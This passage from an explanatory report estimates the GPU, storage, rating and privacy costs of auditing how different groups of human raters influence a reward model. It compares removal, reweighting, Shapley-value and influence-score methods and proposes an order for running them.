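- A reweighting audit that tries four weights per group takes 5 × (1 + 4 × 8) = 165 models. Adding a control with shuffled weights for every setting raises this to 325.
- Training one model per group takes 8 × 5 = 40 models. Tamine and colleagues reconstruct all the coalitions from such models, but the result describes training on one group after another, not on pooled data.

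Influence scores need only one trained model and one gradient for each comparison.

A ninth group would add ten models to the removal audit but double the Shapley audit to 2,555 models. Dividing the same raters into eight different groups would take 80 new runs for the removal audit, because only the five models trained on everyone's comparisons could be reused.

### From runs to dollars

Suppose that fine-tuning a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes 1.5 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU. The retraining costs in the table below are proportional to this assumed time.

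Nebius, a cloud company, has charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 since October 1, 2026, up from $3.85, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, one training run, which takes 1.5 H100-hours, costs $6.75. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report from August, puts the typical price close to $3 an hour, which would make every cost below about a third lower.

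| Audit | Models | GPU-hours | Cost | Cost if training time follows data size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence scores, one seed | 1 | 3.2 | $14 | $14 |
| One model per group | 40 | 60 | $270 | $34 |
| Removal with random controls | 85 | 127.5 | $574 | $506 |
| Reweighting, four weights per group | 165 | 247.5 | $1,114 | $1,114 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,275 | 1,912.5 | $8,606 | $4,320 |

The fourth column assumes that every run takes 1.5 hours. The last column is more realistic if each model makes the same number of passes through its data. Each group belongs to 128 of the 255 coalitions, so one seed of the Shapley audit processes as much data as 128 full runs.

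*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes an Nvidia preference dataset, suggests that training time scales with data size. Training a 70-billion-parameter reward model on all four parts of the dataset took 30 hours on a machine with eight H100s. Training on the parts separately took 14, 6, 6 and 4 hours, also 30 in total.

That larger model needed 30 × 8 = 240 GPU-hours, 160 times the 1.5 hours assumed for the smaller one. At the same price, the removal audit would cost about $92,000 and the exact Shapley audit about $1.4 million, or $690,000 if training time scales with data size. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, found an even wider range across the field, with reported training compute running from a few GPU-hours to several thousand.

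Still, 85 runs is feasible for a research project. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of how the strength of raters' preferences can improve reward models, compared five training methods on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters. It used 30 seeds for each method, or 150 runs in all.

More precise answers cost more. In the earlier example of retraining noise, group 2's effect was hard to distinguish from chance until there were twenty runs of each kind. Using twenty seeds for the 8-billion-parameter model would raise the removal audit to 340 models and about $2,300. If the noise is the same as in that example, showing that no group changes a particular score gap by more than 0.1 would take 69 runs on everyone's data and 69 without each group. That comes to 621 models and about $4,200, before any random controls.

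Measuring a group's effect on the finished language model costs far more. In the *HelpSteer3-Preference* experiments, training a language model against the English reward model took 900 machine-hours, while training that reward model took 24. One language model run would cost 900 × 8 × $4.50 = $32,400. Training with and without one group's ratings, using five seeds for each, would take ten runs and cost $324,000.

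### Storing the gradients

For influence scores, storage is a bigger obstacle than training. In the reward model that Min and colleagues studied, the gradient of one comparison takes up 160 MB, so 15,000 comparisons would need 2.4 TB. Compression reduces each gradient to 256 KB and the total to about 3.8 GB. It seems to lose little accuracy, since the scores with and without compression had a correlation of 0.93 in the sycophancy experiment.

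Calculating and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours for 100,000 comparisons, and computing the influence scores then took 92.3 seconds. At that rate, 15,000 comparisons take about 1.7 hours. The table adds this to the 1.5 hours of training, on the assumption that the gradients would take as long on an H100. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons and would need about 26 hours and 60 GB.

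The auditor can reuse the stored gradients to test new pairs of answers. For 2,000 new pairs, the auditor calculates 2,000 more gradients, which take up about half a gigabyte, and repeats the fast final step. Without compression, the full gradients are too large to keep, so the software has to go back through the training data.

### Cheaper runs, and fewer of them

Low-rank adaptation lets the auditor use cheaper hardware. Min and colleagues could train their reward model with it on a single workstation GPU. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter it adjusts, so adjusting 42 million parameters instead of 8 billion cuts the stored averages from 16 billion numbers to 84 million. The time savings are smaller because every comparison still has to pass through the whole model.

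The method also makes it practical to keep every model for later tests. At two bytes per parameter, 85 full models would take up about 1.4 TB, while 85 sets of adjustments at 160 MB each would take up less than 14 GB. But if the developer fine-tuned all the parameters of the released model, the auditor should repeat a few removals with full fine-tuning, because a group's effect might differ between the two methods.

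Training only a scoring layer on frozen features saves much more. The auditor runs the language model once on every answer, stores the features, and then fits essentially a logistic regression for each coalition. Huang and colleagues needed less than three minutes on a laptop for their whole robustness check of about 50,000 leaderboard votes. Even at three minutes per fit, 255 coalitions would take less than 13 hours, with no need for extra seeds. Each fit could take longer, though, because a scoring layer has thousands of parameters instead of one per ranked item.

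To estimate Shapley values, the auditor can sample some of the orders in which groups might join instead of covering all of them. Twenty random orders of eight groups involve about 96 different coalitions on average, so training with five seeds per coalition would take about 480 models instead of 1,275. Each sampled coalition still needs its own training run, as Tamine and colleagues point out.

Sampling orders saves runs but adds sampling error. In the earlier three-group example, group 2's contribution ranged from −0.494 to 0.633 depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 0.38. If contributions varied as much among eight groups, twenty orders would give a standard error of about 0.085, roughly half the size of group 2's Shapley value. Extra runs are generally better used on new orders than on more seeds for the same ones, because new orders reduce both sampling error and retraining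 noise.

Adding up the values of individual comparisons takes more runs than the exact audit of eight groups, even with sampling. Even if the faster method of Lee and colleagues needed only one model per comparison, a dataset of 15,000 comparisons would take 15,000 runs, nearly twelve times as many as the group audit.

### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

The auditor could also run the whole audit on a smaller reward model. If training time fell in proportion to size, a model with a fourteenth as many parameters, like the smaller version in *PEBS*, would cut the cost of 85 runs from $574 to about $41. This helps only if removing a group has similar effects on both models.

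In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested a similar assumption for language models. They trained models of several sizes on ten different datasets, six of them from single sources such as Wikipedia, and measured each model's average loss on six test sets. Models with 57 million parameters used 175 times less compute than models with 760 million, but the datasets that produced a high loss in the small models generally did so in the large ones too. This held even on some tests where the small models answered no better than chance.

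With 370 times less compute, the match became much weaker on two of the six test sets, both of factual questions. On individual items, the small models' losses tracked the large models' closely for most items in a common-sense sentence completion test, but less closely for questions about a passage. These item-level differences matter for an audit of ranking flips because it depends on individual pairs of answers.

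Khaddaj and colleagues also used influence scores calculated from small image classifiers to predict how the largest classifier would respond to changes in its training data. On ImageNet, scores from a classifier a thousand times smaller did almost as well as the largest classifier's own scores, but neither predicted the results very accurately. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.19 with the smaller classifier's scores and 0.21 with the largest classifier's.

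None of these experiments used reward models, and replacing an entire dataset is a much bigger change than removing an eighth of the raters. A small model is therefore better for choosing which groups to test than for deciding whether a particular ranking flips. An auditor can check the small model by also removing two or three groups, one at a time, from the full-sized model's training data. If the order of the groups' effects differs between the two models, the small model is a poor guide.

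### Raters can cost more than GPUs

Asking raters about their backgrounds is fairly cheap if the developer does it at recruitment. In a hypothetical case, paying 1,500 raters $20 an hour to fill in a five-minute questionnaire would cost $2,500. Asking later means finding the same people again, and some won't reply.

New ratings cost much more. To separate a group's opinions from the prompts its members wrote, the auditor needs people from different groups to judge the same answers. If one person from each of the eight groups judges each of 10,000 pairs, the audit needs 80,000 ratings. At two minutes each and the same hourly pay, these cost about $53,000, more than 90 times as much as the removal audit. Two minutes may be too low an estimate, since raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* are told to give ratings on five scales and written explanations.

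*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists three datasets with human ratings, which average 3.5, 4 and 7.56 ratings per pair. If there are eight groups of raters, none of these datasets can have a rating from every group on every pair. If four raters are drawn at random from eight equal groups, the chance that a given group rated a given pair is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or 41%.

An audit also needs enough people in each group. Splitting MultiPref's 227 raters into eight groups would put about 28 in each. If each person gave one independent vote on a question that divides the group evenly, the share choosing either answer would have a standard error of 9.4 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 100 people per group, or 800 in all. Training more models on the same 227 people's ratings doesn't reduce this error.

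Collecting personal attributes creates a privacy risk that grows as the groups get smaller. PRISM has only three Sikh participants, so publishing the effect of removing their ratings would reveal something about those three people's opinions. Influence scores for individual raters would reveal even more. European Union law generally requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground for using data about ethnicity, religion or political opinions. A rater who agreed to compare chatbot answers hasn't necessarily agreed to an analysis of how their religion affected the result.

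The people who train the models need only a code for each rater's group, so one simple precaution is to have someone else keep the list that links codes to attributes. The auditor can also withhold results for groups below a minimum size, such as 20 people. This protects their members, but readers of the audit then can't tell whether those groups' ratings affected the reward model.

### A sensible order

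Because the audits differ so much in price, it makes sense to use the cheap ones to decide where to run the expensive ones. The auditor should fix the groups, the test pairs and the rules for moving to the next step in advance, to avoid stopping at the first convenient result. The costs below are for the 8-billion-parameter model, at $6.75 per run.

1. Count the raters in each group, the subjects they rated and the pairs they share with other groups. This needs no training, and it may show that the dataset can't answer the question. If one group supplied nearly all the comparisons about religion, for example, the auditor should arrange new ratings before paying for GPUs.
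2. Train five models on everyone's comparisons, for about $34. Their disagreements show how noisy the rankings are and whether five seeds will be enough. Every later audit of the pooled model can reuse them.
3. Calculate influence scores for all five models, for about $37 more. The stored gradients also show which groups pull the model in the same direction, and so might hide each other's influence.
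4. Remove the groups with the largest scores, any group that dominates a subject, and one or two groups with small scores as a check. Four groups with random controls take 40 more models, or $270. Removing two suspicious pairs of groups together, with controls, takes another 20 models, or $135. These runs come before any reweighting because they test the influence scores directly.
5. Try different weights for groups whose share of the data is hard to defend. Realistic targets, such as a group's share of the product's users, are more useful than the same four weights for everyone. Two weights for each of two groups, with controls, take 40 models.
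6. Calculate Shapley values only if someone needs to divide credit among the groups, or if the joint removals reveal a lot of overlap. With four broad groups, the exact values take 15 × 5 = 75 models, or about $506. With eight, sampling some of the orders first will show whether the differences between groups are large enough to justify the full calculation.

If the groups are equal in size, the auditor can use a different random draw for each run of the random controls in step 4, and then compare every group with all 20 single-group controls instead of only five. If the groups differ greatly in size, each needs its own controls, and it may be worth running more of them before step 5.
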